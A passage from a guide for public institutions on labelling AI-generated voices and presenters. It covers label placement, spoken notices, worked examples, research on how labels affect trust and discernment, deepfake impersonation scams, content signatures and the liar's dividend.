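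Some people miss even a prominent label. Prajod and Cools put theirs at the top of each article and told participants to read it, but six of the 40 did not notice or read it in at least one session. Prajod and Cools excluded these six, so their results cover only people who saw the label. In the Florida State study, 53 of 500 people could not identify the label they had just seen.

In user tests, the EU's basic "AI" icon performed better on every measure when a text label accompanied it, according to the European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that the tests took place across EU member states and examined noticeability and clarity. The Commission's summary does not give the size of the improvement. One of its examples is a video with the words "voices generated with"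 followed by the "AI" icon, which would suit a synthetic narrator over real footage.

Cropping a video for a phone can remove a label in the top right corner, where the EU Code suggests putting it. An upright frame cut from the middle of a widescreen video keeps only about a third of the width, so both top corners are lost. The institution should make its own upright version and reposition the label. It should also check where each app puts its buttons, since CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* advises keeping the icon clear of overlays.

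The label should not wait for the credits, since trust falls further when people learn about the AI afterwards.

### Disclosing AI to people who only listen

Radio listeners who miss a spoken notice can't go back to it the way readers can look back at a label. People who tune in late miss a notice given at the opening, and clips shared online usually leave it out. Stations can address these problems with spoken sentences, repeated reminders and signature sounds, each of which has different weaknesses.

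**A spoken sentence** is the clearest label because listeners don't have to learn what it means. It should use everyday words in the programme's language. One of Prajod and Cools' participants doubted that their mother would understand a notice describing AI as an extra layer of editing: "I don't know what she would understand from that." The synthetic voice should usually speak the notice itself. If a human announcer introduces "an AI-generated voice", some listeners will wonder which of the two voices the announcer means.

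Repeated reminders reach people who tune in late. Suppose listeners join a long programme at random moments and each stays for ten minutes. If the station repeats a four-second reminder every *T* minutes, the next one is on average *T*/2 minutes away when a listener joins. The listener is certain to hear one before leaving if *T* is ten or less, and has a 10/*T* chance if *T* is longer.

| Time between reminders | Average wait | Listeners who hear one | Share of airtime |
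|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 17% | 0.1% |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 33% | 0.2% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% | 0.4% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100% | 0.7% |

Frequent reminders take up little airtime, so the main limit on them is listeners' patience. A music station could include the reminder whenever it announces its name. Every emergency warning should carry the notice, because a listener may hear only one. The first draft of the EU Code would have required repeated notices in any deep fake audio longer than 30 seconds, according to BCLP's *The AI Office has published its first code of practice on transparency*, but the final version does not specify an interval.

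Reminders seldom reach people who see only a clip. A random 30-second clip from a programme with a four-second reminder every 15 minutes has a 26/900 chance, or about 3%, of containing the whole reminder. Hidden data in the file is not a dependable substitute. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which social media platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. People tend to share whatever is easiest to share, so a station can reduce the problem by publishing its own clips of popular items, each with the notice at the start and a label on the picture.

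**A signature sound** can be short enough to play before every item, so a clip of a complete item would include it. It also works in any language but, like China's Morse code signal, means nothing to a new listener. In December 2025, the first draft of the EU Code asked for evidence on an audio version of the common icon (European Commission, 2025). Until a common sound exists, each station would have to teach its audience a different one.

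A sound probably works best alongside a sentence. The station would play the two together at the start of the programme, then the sound alone before each item. A faint sound running under the voice throughout would remain in any excerpt, but it would make speech harder to follow for people with hearing loss.

An accessible label needs more than one format. Blind people need a spoken notice in a video, and a text label that a screen reader can detect on a website. Deaf people need the notice in the captions and the transcript. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, advised the drafters of the EU Code that audio, text and video may each need a different design. It also recommended testing icons and messages with users before introducing them. A station could play its bulletin to a few listeners, some of them from halfway through, and ask who or what was speaking and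 who wrote the words.

### Example: a three-minute radio bulletin

Suppose Radio Estuary, an invented local station in Ireland, broadcasts a three-minute bulletin at seven each morning. Its journalists write the script, an editor called Aoife Byrne checks it, and a synthetic voice reads it. A weak disclosure might come at the end:

> "Parts of this programme may have been produced with the assistance of AI technologies, in line with our commitment to responsible innovation."

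A better one would follow the station's opening jingle:

> "You are listening to an AI-generated voice with the seven o'clock news from Radio Estuary. Our journalists wrote the bulletin, and Aoife Byrne edited it."

The bulletin would then finish with a reminder:

> "That was Radio Estuary's news in an AI-generated voice. To report a mistake, text the studio."

The most important change is that listeners now learn about the voice before the first story, and the jingle gives them a moment to start paying attention. Anyone who joins late waits less than three minutes for the reminder at the end. Another reminder in the middle would add little to such a short bulletin.

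The station cuts "may have been" from the label because it knows whether it used AI. It changes "parts of this programme" to "voice", since a listener could otherwise suspect any of the stories. It changes "with the assistance of" to "AI-generated" because no person spoke the words. It also drops "technologies" and "responsible innovation", which take time to say and give listeners nothing they can use.

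The new sentence about the journalists corrects the common assumption that AI did everything, but the station can use it only when it is true. If software drafted the stories, the honest version is "AI drafted the bulletin, and Aoife Byrne checked it." Naming Byrne shows who is responsible, and the invitation to text the studio gives listeners a quick way to reach the newsroom.

Together, the additions come to about 27 words. At 150 words a minute they take 11 seconds, a noticeable 6% of the bulletin. If the station needs some of that time back, it should shorten the second sentence to "Our journalists wrote the bulletin" and put Byrne's name on the website. For phones and car displays, it can show the "AI" label with the words "AI-generated voice, script by our journalists".

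### Example: a 60-second public health video

Suppose a national health agency in the EU wants people over 65 to get a flu vaccination. Its nurses write a script, Dr Marta Silva approves it, and the agency makes a one-minute video with a realistic presenter who doesn't exist. In the weak version, the presenter wears a uniform and begins, "Hello, I'm Nurse Emma." The better version begins:

> "This presenter and voice are AI-generated. Dr Marta Silva of the health agency approved the advice."

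The table sets out the other changes and the reason for each.

| Weak version | Better version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform, a name and a profession | Ordinary clothes and no name | Viewers could think that a registered nurse is advising them |
| No spoken notice | A notice in the first two sentences | Blind viewers, and people listening from across the room, can't see an icon |
| A small grey "AI" icon in a bottom corner | The icon at top right with the words "AI-generated presenter", in strong contrast | The EU icon performed better with words, and captions often cover the bottom of the picture |
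| The icon appears for the last three seconds | The icon stays on screen throughout | People who leave early still see it, and so do people who later see a clip or a screenshot |
| "AI-assisted content" in the description | "AI-generated presenter and voice. Our nurses wrote the script." | "Assisted" could mean anything from spell-checking to a wholly synthetic video |
| No approval date | "Approved by Dr Marta Silva, 2 November 2026" on the final screen, with a helpline number | Viewers can tell whether the advice is current and ask about it |
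| A link to the agency's general AI policy | A link to a page about this video | Anyone who wants more detail can find it without lengthening the notice |
| Captions that start with the vaccination advice | Captions and a transcript that include the notice | Deaf viewers get the same information as everyone else |

The spoken notice takes about six seconds, a tenth of the video, and comes when many people are deciding whether to keep watching. An agency that finds viewers leaving at that point can cut the opening to "This presenter is AI-generated", which takes about two seconds, and mention Dr Silva after the main advice. It should not move the whole notice to the end, because some viewers who leave early have already heard enough to act on the advice.

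## Testing whether audiences trust the right things

An institution that judges a label only by whether it raises or lowers trust can easily choose the wrong one. A broadcaster might play listeners a mix of true and false items in a synthetic voice and ask which ones they believe. If they believe 80% of the true items and 40% of the false ones without a label, their discernment, the gap between the two, is 40 points. If the label "AI-generated voice" lowers those figures to 70% and 30%, trust falls by ten points but discernment is still 40, so listeners are no better at telling true from false.

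Label B adds a short web address where listeners can check each item. With this label, listeners believe 78% of the true items and 26% of the false ones, which raises discernment to 52 points.

| | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment | Correct judgements if 95% of items are true | Correct judgements if half are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 79% | 70% |
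| Label A | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70% | 70% |
| Label B | 78% | 26% | 52 points | 78% | 76% |

Higher trust is no better as a measure. With a warmer voice, audiences might believe 90% of the true items instead of 80%, and 50% of the false ones instead of 40%. Trust would rise by ten points, but discernment, the gap between the two percentages, would still be 40 points.

Discernment has a weakness too, which appears in the last two columns. A correct judgement there means believing a true item or rejecting a false one. If the broadcaster is right 95% of the time, label A makes listeners wrong much more often, because it mostly leads them to doubt true items. Even label B slightly reduces correct judgements. A reliable institution should therefore measure belief in its true items as well as discernment. It should also consider how harmful each mistake is, since believing a forged request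 for bank details is worse than doubting a true traffic report.

### How well people can tell on their own

Most people can't reliably hear that a voice is synthetic, so they depend heavily on being told. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a study by Barrington and colleagues (2025) that tested clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a recording was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

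*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that people's accuracy in detecting fake voices varies widely between studies but mostly falls between 60% and 80%. People do better in their native language, so those listening in a second language may need a label more. Listeners can miss a clone even when they know the speaker. In one of the experiments, people who knew a university professor identified a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time.

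Two experiments found that people distinguished synthetic from human speech less accurately than chance. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. Participants listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current software can imitate, and they often mistook human recordings for artificial ones. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. Participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet they rated its quality differently from that of real speech, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign that the speech was synthetic.

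These studies used short clips, often from strangers, and did not test people listening to a familiar station in everyday life. Even so, the results give an institution no reason to assume that its audience will notice a synthetic voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also reports that, in experiments on political speeches, people found deepfakes harder to spot when text-to-speech software supplied the voice than when an actor did.

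Faces are also hard to judge. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026), 169 people rated 320 AI-generated portraits, and only 82 of the portraits reliably looked artificial by a fairly strict criterion. The portraits came from older versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Portraits from newer versions would probably fool more people, although a moving mouth may give viewers clues that a still picture doesn't. In an earlier study that the paper describes, the people who made the most mistakes about faces were also the most confident.

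### Warned viewers still use what they saw

Knowing that a video is synthetic does not stop people from relying on it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional confessions. In the second, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which a local official admitted taking a bribe. The video was either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake. Beforehand, participants received either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. The table gives the share who thought the official was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

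| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group, where noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, 10.4% thought the official was guilty based on the video. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. Disbelief in the warning does not explain the rest, because in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. The third experiment had a similar result with a video made with generative AI, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

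The setting may have exaggerated the effect. The official was a fictional character, and viewers had almost no other information, so some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out. But in two further experiments, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also found that a specific warning only partly reduced a deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt. Undermining the credibility of the witness in the video did not make the warning work better.

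A label saying that a presenter is synthetic is much milder than a warning that a video is fake, and the presenter's advice is usually sound. An institution should therefore expect the label to protect people even less from the institution's own errors. If a synthetic nurse gives the wrong dose, viewers who know she is synthetic may still remember the dose and take it. The institution has to correct the mistake as prominently as it made it.

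The general warning made people less sure of the official's guilt even when the video was real, although they were no more likely to think it was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings at all. A station that announces that "some voices you hear may be AI-generated" is giving a very similar warning, and may cast doubt on its human reporters. A notice about one particular item avoids this.

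### How labels make unlabelled items more believable

The implied authenticity effect takes its name from the implied truth effect, which Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found with fact-checkers' warnings. It works in four steps:

1. People see warnings on some items and conclude that somebody is checking.
2. They come to an item with no warning. Either nobody has checked it or it has passed the check, and they can't tell which.
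3. Some of them assume that it has passed.
4. They believe it more than they would have if there had been no warnings anywhere, even when it is false.

According to MIT News, 6,739 Americans took part in the two experiments, judging true and false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. In the first, a warning lowered belief in a false headline by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in headlines without warnings rose by about 0.01. That rise was small, but it applied to every headline without a warning, and these usually far outnumber headlines with one. Marking true stories as "Verified" removed this effect, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline was true.

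People make the same inference about origin when they see AI labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users, who saw 12 posts and judged whether each pictured event had happened. Six of the images were AI-generated, and two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six. Labels lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in all the unlabelled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

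That increase isn't necessarily harmful. It was 0.024 for real photographs and only 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the labels mostly helped people trust real photographs. But the two increases did not differ reliably, so the experiment was too small to establish this.

Results from other tests differ on the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect. Seeing labelled images led people to assume that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but it also made them more sceptical in general, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

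The clearest evidence on discernment comes from Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 social media posts that combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. Two groups saw AI labels and one saw none. The labels raised correct judgements of false claims with AI images from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people in the labelled groups also used the label as a shortcut for deciding what was true, so they believed fewer of the true claims with AI images and more of the false claims with human-made images than the unlabelled group did.

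Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured discernment with a statistic called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that someone cannot tell true from false. The statistic is useful because a general tendency to believe or doubt everything affects it less than it affects a simple average. The invented listeners score nearly the same with label A (1.05) as without a label (1.10). In the experiment, labels reduced *d′* from 0.47 to 0.41, equivalent to roughly two percentage points of discernment. The difference was barely statistically significant, so it is better evidence that labels don't help overall than that they do much harm.

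### When people know that real and artificial items are mixed

Suspicion can also spread from synthetic items to real ones. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, this lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Jakesch and colleagues named this the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon's bookshop as such a mixture, since readers cannot verify who wrote a book and can suspect any title.

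Höltervennhoff and colleagues found signs of the same suspicion. In one of their groups every AI image carried a label, yet 67% of the participants later said they had noticed unlabelled ones. The question encouraged that answer, but the result suggests that people don't assume labelling is complete. Mistaken suspicion can also harm an outlet's reputation. In the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, readers who thought their picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to rate the outlet's quality highly, even when the picture was a real photograph. As with demand for the newsletter, readers' low opinion of the outlet may have come before their suspicion.

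If a station uses both human and synthetic voices, listeners might trust the unlabelled ones more because they assume the station labels every synthetic voice, or they might start to question whether any of the voices are human. The first reaction seems more likely if listeners think the labelling is thorough, but nobody has tested this with presenters.

The obvious precaution is to name human presenters too, as radio stations have long done. With a credit such as "Read by Maria Costa", listeners have less to infer from the absence of a label. The success of the "Verified" tags supports this idea only indirectly, because those tags marked a story as accurate, which a presenter's name doesn't do. An impostor can also put a human name on a forgery.

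### When the label contradicts the face

Mitrevska and colleagues tested wrong labels directly. They showed 30 people 240 portraits, half real and half AI-generated, while tracking their eye movements and recording their brains' electrical activity with electroencephalography (EEG). The portraits had the label "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or no label, and some of the labels were false.

Real and AI-generated faces produced almost identical brain responses. The labels made more difference. When a label contradicted the face, a brain signal called the P3 tended to be stronger than for an unlabelled face. The P3 appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a picture does, and researchers associate it with revising a first interpretation. The estimated increase was 0.17 microvolts, but the finding is tentative because the plausible range (−0.02 to 0.36) includes zero. The evidence from eye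 movements was firmer. People looked at labelled faces more times but more briefly, and spent about as long on them overall as on unlabelled faces.

People may therefore check a label against the face and notice when the two conflict. But they could do so only if the face looked artificial, and the researchers had tried to use AI portraits that did. With a convincing synthetic presenter, viewers would have much less evidence to check the label against, and would probably accept a false one without hesitation. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, a third of the images in one group had the wrong label or wrongly lacked one, and people still relied on the labels.

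Institutions can mislabel videos by accident. A video template may put the "AI" icon on every clip, including an interview with a real doctor, or an editor may reuse a caption from the previous day. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a false warning on the real video reduced the share of participants who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. Institutions should check labels as carefully as they check scripts.

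### If a label marks only origin

Germani objects that origin labels do not indicate accuracy, and warns that they may give people false confidence in unlabelled content. The experiments partly support this, since people do use labels as a shortcut for judging truth and are often misled. If the only aim of disclosure were to help people spot false claims, the label "AI-generated" would be a poor way to do it.

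However, people also need to know some things about a synthetic presenter's origin. A patient may want to know whether her own surgeon recorded the advice, and a viewer may want to know whether the reporter visited the flooded town. They can't work this out by listening, even if the content is accurate, so someone has to tell them. An origin label succeeds here if it corrects mistaken beliefs about origin without changing how much people believe the advice.

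It seems possible for a label to tell people how something was made without changing whether they believe it. In the first experiment in *It Works When It Works*, labels made people think that humans had been less involved in making an image, but did not affect whether they thought its content was true. This conflicts with the results from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who had told participants to identify false claims. People looking for falsehoods may be more likely to use any clue they are given than people listening to the morning news.

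An institution can also give information about accuracy separately by naming whoever checked the script, as Germani recommends. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) found that people respond strongly to direct signals about accuracy. They had 1,000 people rate 21 political headlines, some of which came with a verdict from ChatGPT. Ratings followed the verdicts, from highest for "accurate" to lowest for "inaccurate".

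The same readiness to follow makes a careless assurance dangerous. "Our doctors checked this" will probably make people believe the advice more, including any errors the doctors missed. Warnings such as "misleading" are no substitute, because an institution is unlikely to attach one to its own message. In the German experiment, "misleading" lowered belief about as much as "AI-generated" did.

Some messages do improve discernment. In *I Think This News Is Accurate*, asking people to endorse the accuracy of headlines made them less willing to share false ones and more willing to share real ones. The request worked by making them think about accuracy, which an origin label doesn't require them to do.

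### A test an institution can run

Suppose a health agency wants to choose between two spoken labels for its synthetic voice. It could prepare 24 clips of about 15 seconds each, with six true and six false claims in the synthetic voice and the same number in a human voice. Each claim should appear in both voices, for different listeners, so that an unusually hard claim doesn't make one voice look worse. The false claims should be harmless, such as a wrong clinic opening time, and never a wrong dose.

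The agency would then assign people at random to three groups:

- The control group hears no labels.
- The second group hears "AI-generated voice" before each synthetic clip.
- The third group hears "AI-generated voice. Our clinicians approved the script" before each synthetic clip.

The human clips never carry a label, so any change in how people judge them shows that labelling the synthetic clips has made unlabelled ones seem more authentic or more suspect. In the third group, the assurance also comes before false claims, to test whether it makes people believe errors. Because the control group does not know which voices are synthetic, the test should not go on air. A university partner could run it as research, with consent, an ethics review and a full explanation afterwards. In the EU, the agency should confirm beforehand that the research exemption applies.

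| What to ask or record | What it measures |
|---|---|
| After each clip: "Is this claim true?" | Discernment, and belief in true items |
| At the end: "Which voices were AI-generated? Who approved the words?" | Whether people understood the label |
| A short quiz on the true clips | Learning, which fell slightly with a label in the experiment on CDC posts |
| Whether people open a link to check a claim | Behaviour |

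To find the number of people needed in each group, the agency has to decide on the smallest difference in *d′* that would matter:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²*

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also used six true and six false items of each kind, and their standard deviation was about 0.75. A difference of 0.15 corresponds to about five percentage points of discernment for listeners who believe 80% of true items and 40% of false ones. The formula gives 15.7 × (0.75 ÷ 0.15)², or about 393 people per group. If 30% drop out before a follow-up, the agency should start with about 560 per group, or 1,700 in all.

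This would still miss small effects. Detecting a drop of 0.06, the size Höltervennhoff and colleagues found, would take about 2,450 people per group even if nobody dropped out. A professional body that can't afford either test could check whether people understand the label. About 90 people per group are enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who know who approved the words.

When someone gets all six true items right, their score is 100% and *z* is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of items believed and 1 to the number heard for every participant.

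The follow-up should come three or four weeks later, because the effect of a label may fade. One study of warnings on false news is titled *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted: fake news warnings help briefly, but bias returns with time*. The agency would present the claims again in writing, without voices or labels, and ask people which are true, who approved them and how far they trust the agency. If any false claim could affect someone's health or money, the agency should correct it at the end of the first session and use the follow-up to check whether people remember the correction.

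The agency should write down its decision rule before seeing any results. It might adopt the longer label only if discernment is at least as high as with the shorter one and belief in true items is no more than three points below the control group's. It should also reject the longer label if the assurance raises belief in false claims as much as in true ones. If the test shows no clear difference between the two labels, the agency can use whichever more people understood.

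## Preventing impersonation when official voices are synthetic

An institution can't stop an impostor from copying its label, even if the label is well chosen and tested. An agency that uses only human presenters can tell people that any synthetic clip in its name is fake. Once it starts using a synthetic presenter, it needs another way to show which clips are genuine.

### Recent impersonations

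In early May 2026, a Facebook advertisement in New Zealand showed what looked like a television interview, in which a copy of the news presenter Mike McRoberts questioned a copy of Divya Perumal, an eye doctor, about a product that supposedly reversed glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), Perumal contacted the police, the online safety agency Netsafe and two professional bodies. She also tried to report the advertisement to Facebook's owner, Meta, but the form required the web address of a post, and the advertisement had no ordinary one.

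Doctors in other countries have also been impersonated. *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) reported that advertisements imitating prominent Canadian doctors were costing patients money, and that there was still no clear way to get the videos taken down. In Belgium, the university hospital UZ Gent warned the public about fake videos of its doctors, including Piet Hoebeke. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reported in *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026) that one physician's relative had believed a fake.

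Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages, in English and Spanish, that used AI-generated health content to sell supplements and guides. Together they had more than 81.5 million followers, although people who follow several of them are counted more than once.

Fake newsreaders have mostly spread political falsehoods. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) found about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with more than three million views in total, or roughly 6,000 each on average. According to The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026), the videos came from a network of 30 accounts that posted between October 2025 and June 2026, and 98% of the presenters were AI-generated. A typical video opened with a true event and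 then added false information. These accounts imitated the style of television news, but other fakes copy particular hosts. Veltman's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) reported that deepfakes of American late-night hosts such as Jimmy Kimmel and Jon Stewart are easier to make than other kinds. The same is probably true of newsreaders, who also sit at a desk and appear in many hours of public footage.

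The costliest of these cases took place on a private video call. The victim received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the secretary to Singapore's cabinet, inviting him to a meeting. On Zoom he saw synthetic copies of the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, the president, a minister and several foreign dignitaries, who discussed funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz. A fake lawyer then took over, and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), as Beltran (2026) reported in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*

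Criminals have also cloned the voices of less famous officials. In October 2026, Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán and members of his family. They are accused of extorting judges, governors and employees of the presidency by cloning their voices (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026). In the United States, scammers cloned a sheriff's voice (Cole, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, 2026). The FBI also warned that scammers were using cloned voices of midterm candidates to steal money and voters' data (Markovic, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026).

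Officials and platforms have begun to respond to impersonation. Singapore's former prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, posted a video in which he acted out a scam call from himself (AsiaOne, *'A call from me?'*, 2026). In November 2026, TikTok launched a worldwide tool that helps public figures find and report AI copies of themselves, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The tool is for politicians and accounts with many followers, so a hospital doctor with a few hundred probably wouldn't qualify.

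There is no sign that any of these impostors started from an official clone. SmarterArticles suggests that Perumal's came from the kind of footage that exists of any working specialist, such as a conference talk or a clinic video. An institution therefore can't protect its staff simply by refusing to use synthetic presenters.

### Does official use help impostors?

An agency's use of a synthetic voice could help impostors by changing what people are used to. If the agency has never used one, a journalist or platform that finds that a clip is synthetic can dismiss it immediately. Once the agency adopts one, they also have to find out whether it authorised the clip. Ordinary listeners may also stop treating an odd pause or a misplaced stress as a warning. A label doesn't solve this, because an impostor can copy it in seconds. A fake that opens with "AI-generated voice. Our clinicians approved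 the script" might even sound more official than one without a label.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. Most listeners can't reliably hear that a voice is synthetic, so they lose little warning of a fake when official voices are synthetic too. The warning is lost mainly to those with detection software or expert help, including the platforms that decide whether to remove a clip. No known experiment has tested whether people who regularly hear a genuine synthetic official are easier to fool with a fake one, and there is no count of how often impostors copy an institution's AI label.

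The opposing argument is that consistent labelling makes exceptions stand out. If an agency labels every synthetic clip, a synthetic clip without a label must be either a mistake or a fake. Digital signatures could have the same effect. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says audiences "may increasingly" become suspicious of content without provenance information as signatures become common.

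That is a forecast, and experiments on visible labels mostly suggest the opposite. Labelling some items makes people slightly more willing to believe unlabelled ones (the implied authenticity effect), so an impostor may gain by leaving the label off. IPTC also cites a study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway which, according to its title, found that provenance labels increase trust in digital news platforms, but trusting labelled items more doesn't necessarily make people suspicious of unlabelled ones.

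Both arguments could be right at different times. Platform moderators lose a simple rule on the day the agency adopts a synthetic presenter, but the public may take years to learn that a missing signature is a bad sign, if it ever does.

### A thousand clips in an agency's name

How easily people can identify fake official clips depends on what impostors can copy. Suppose 1,000 clips are circulating in a health agency's name. The agency made 900 with human presenters, and impostors made the other 100 with synthetic voices. In this case, anyone who can establish that a clip is synthetic knows it is fake.

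The agency then switches 300 of its clips to a synthetic presenter. There are now 400 synthetic clips, and 75% of them are genuine. Someone who still rejects every synthetic clip will miss 300 genuine messages, while someone who accepts them all will believe 100 fakes.

If the agency labels its 300 synthetic clips and no impostor copies the label, every labelled clip is genuine. But if impostors copy the label onto 60 of their fakes, 60 of the 360 labelled clips are fake.

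| Clips | Genuine | Fake | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Synthetic, with or without a label | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Labelled | 300 | 60 | 83% |
| Synthetic but not labelled | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| All clips without a label | 600 | 40 | 94% |

Someone with perfect detection software could still reject the 40 unlabelled synthetic clips. A listener who can't tell human from synthetic voices has only the label to go by, and labelled clips are now more likely to be fake than unlabelled ones (17% against 6%). In this example, a label is a sign that a clip is genuine only if fewer than a third of the fakes carry it, because a third of the agency's own clips do. The agency should still use the label, because it tells people how the agency made the clip and the law may require it, but the agency can't rely on it to prove who made the clip.

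A signature that impostors can't forge provides that proof. If the agency signs all 900 of its clips, every clip with a valid signature is genuine, no matter how many fakes copy the label. A missing signature suggests a fake more strongly when more of the genuine clips still have theirs on reaching the audience.

| Genuine clips that arrive with a signature | Unsigned genuine clips | Unsigned fakes | Share of unsigned clips that are genuine |
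|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 270 (30%) | 630 | 100 | 86% |
| 600 (67%) | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 810 (90%) | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 900 (100%) | 0 | 100 | 0% |

If 30% of signatures survive, a missing signature is only weak evidence that a clip is fake. Even if 67% survive, someone who rejected every unsigned clip would find that three of every four clips they rejected were genuine. The agency should also sign its human presenters' clips, because if it signed only the 300 synthetic ones, the other 600 genuine clips would always arrive unsigned.

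### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also make real recordings easier to deny. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. A person recorded saying something damaging can claim that AI made the recording, and the claim becomes more plausible as more people believe that fakes are common.

An institution that clones its leaders' voices may make it easier for them to dismiss real recordings as fake. Suppose a leaked recording captures an agency's director admitting that she hid a problem with a vaccine. If the agency has already published dozens of messages in a clone of her voice, she can point out that a convincing clone exists and that several employees can use it.

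*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a matter of probability. Let *π* be the share of recordings that are synthetic fakes, and *c* the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature nobody can forge. Leaving out the deepfake detector that the book includes in its model, the calculation is:

*chance that an unsigned recording is genuine = (1 − π)(1 − c) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − c) + π]*

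The liar's dividend is 1 minus this figure. In the example of the agency's clips, where 10% are fake and none are signed, the dividend is 10%. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed, the dividend rises to 53% for unsigned recordings and falls to zero for signed ones, which the book calls "a price on not signing".

Signing therefore protects an agency's announcements but doesn't help the public hold its director to account, because nobody signs a leaked recording on the agency's behalf. The missing signature may even help her deny that the recording is real. Those harmed include whistleblowers and bystanders with phones, some of whom have good reason not to sign anything. Masnick, writing on Techdirt, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary maker wants to pass on damning footage anonymously. Her editing software, which supports provenance metadata,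 asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it.

A newsroom can reduce this risk by checking the source's identity privately and signing the footage itself. IPTC recommends that publishers remove all existing provenance metadata, then add only what they are willing to vouch for.

There is little direct evidence on how often the excuse works. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions in Sudan to a July 2023 post by the politician Mubarak Ardol, who suggested that AI voice imitation was being used to manipulate the public. People showed less trust and more uncertainty in response to his post than to one containing an actual deepfake. Some didn't accept the explanation, and one replied that Ardol wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice. Claiming that AI was used can therefore leave people unsure without necessarily clearing the person who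 makes the claim.

In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, 小寺 (2026) describes how the purpose of provenance technology is shifting from exposing fakes to authenticating genuine video, partly because of the disinformation Ukraine's public broadcaster has faced during the war.

### Written consent and limits

The safeguards begin with the person whose voice the institution wants to clone, since she will probably be the first person a fraud victim blames. Besides settling pay, programmes and the right to leave, a written agreement can make fakes easier to expose. It should specify:

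- the subjects and languages for which the institution may use the clone
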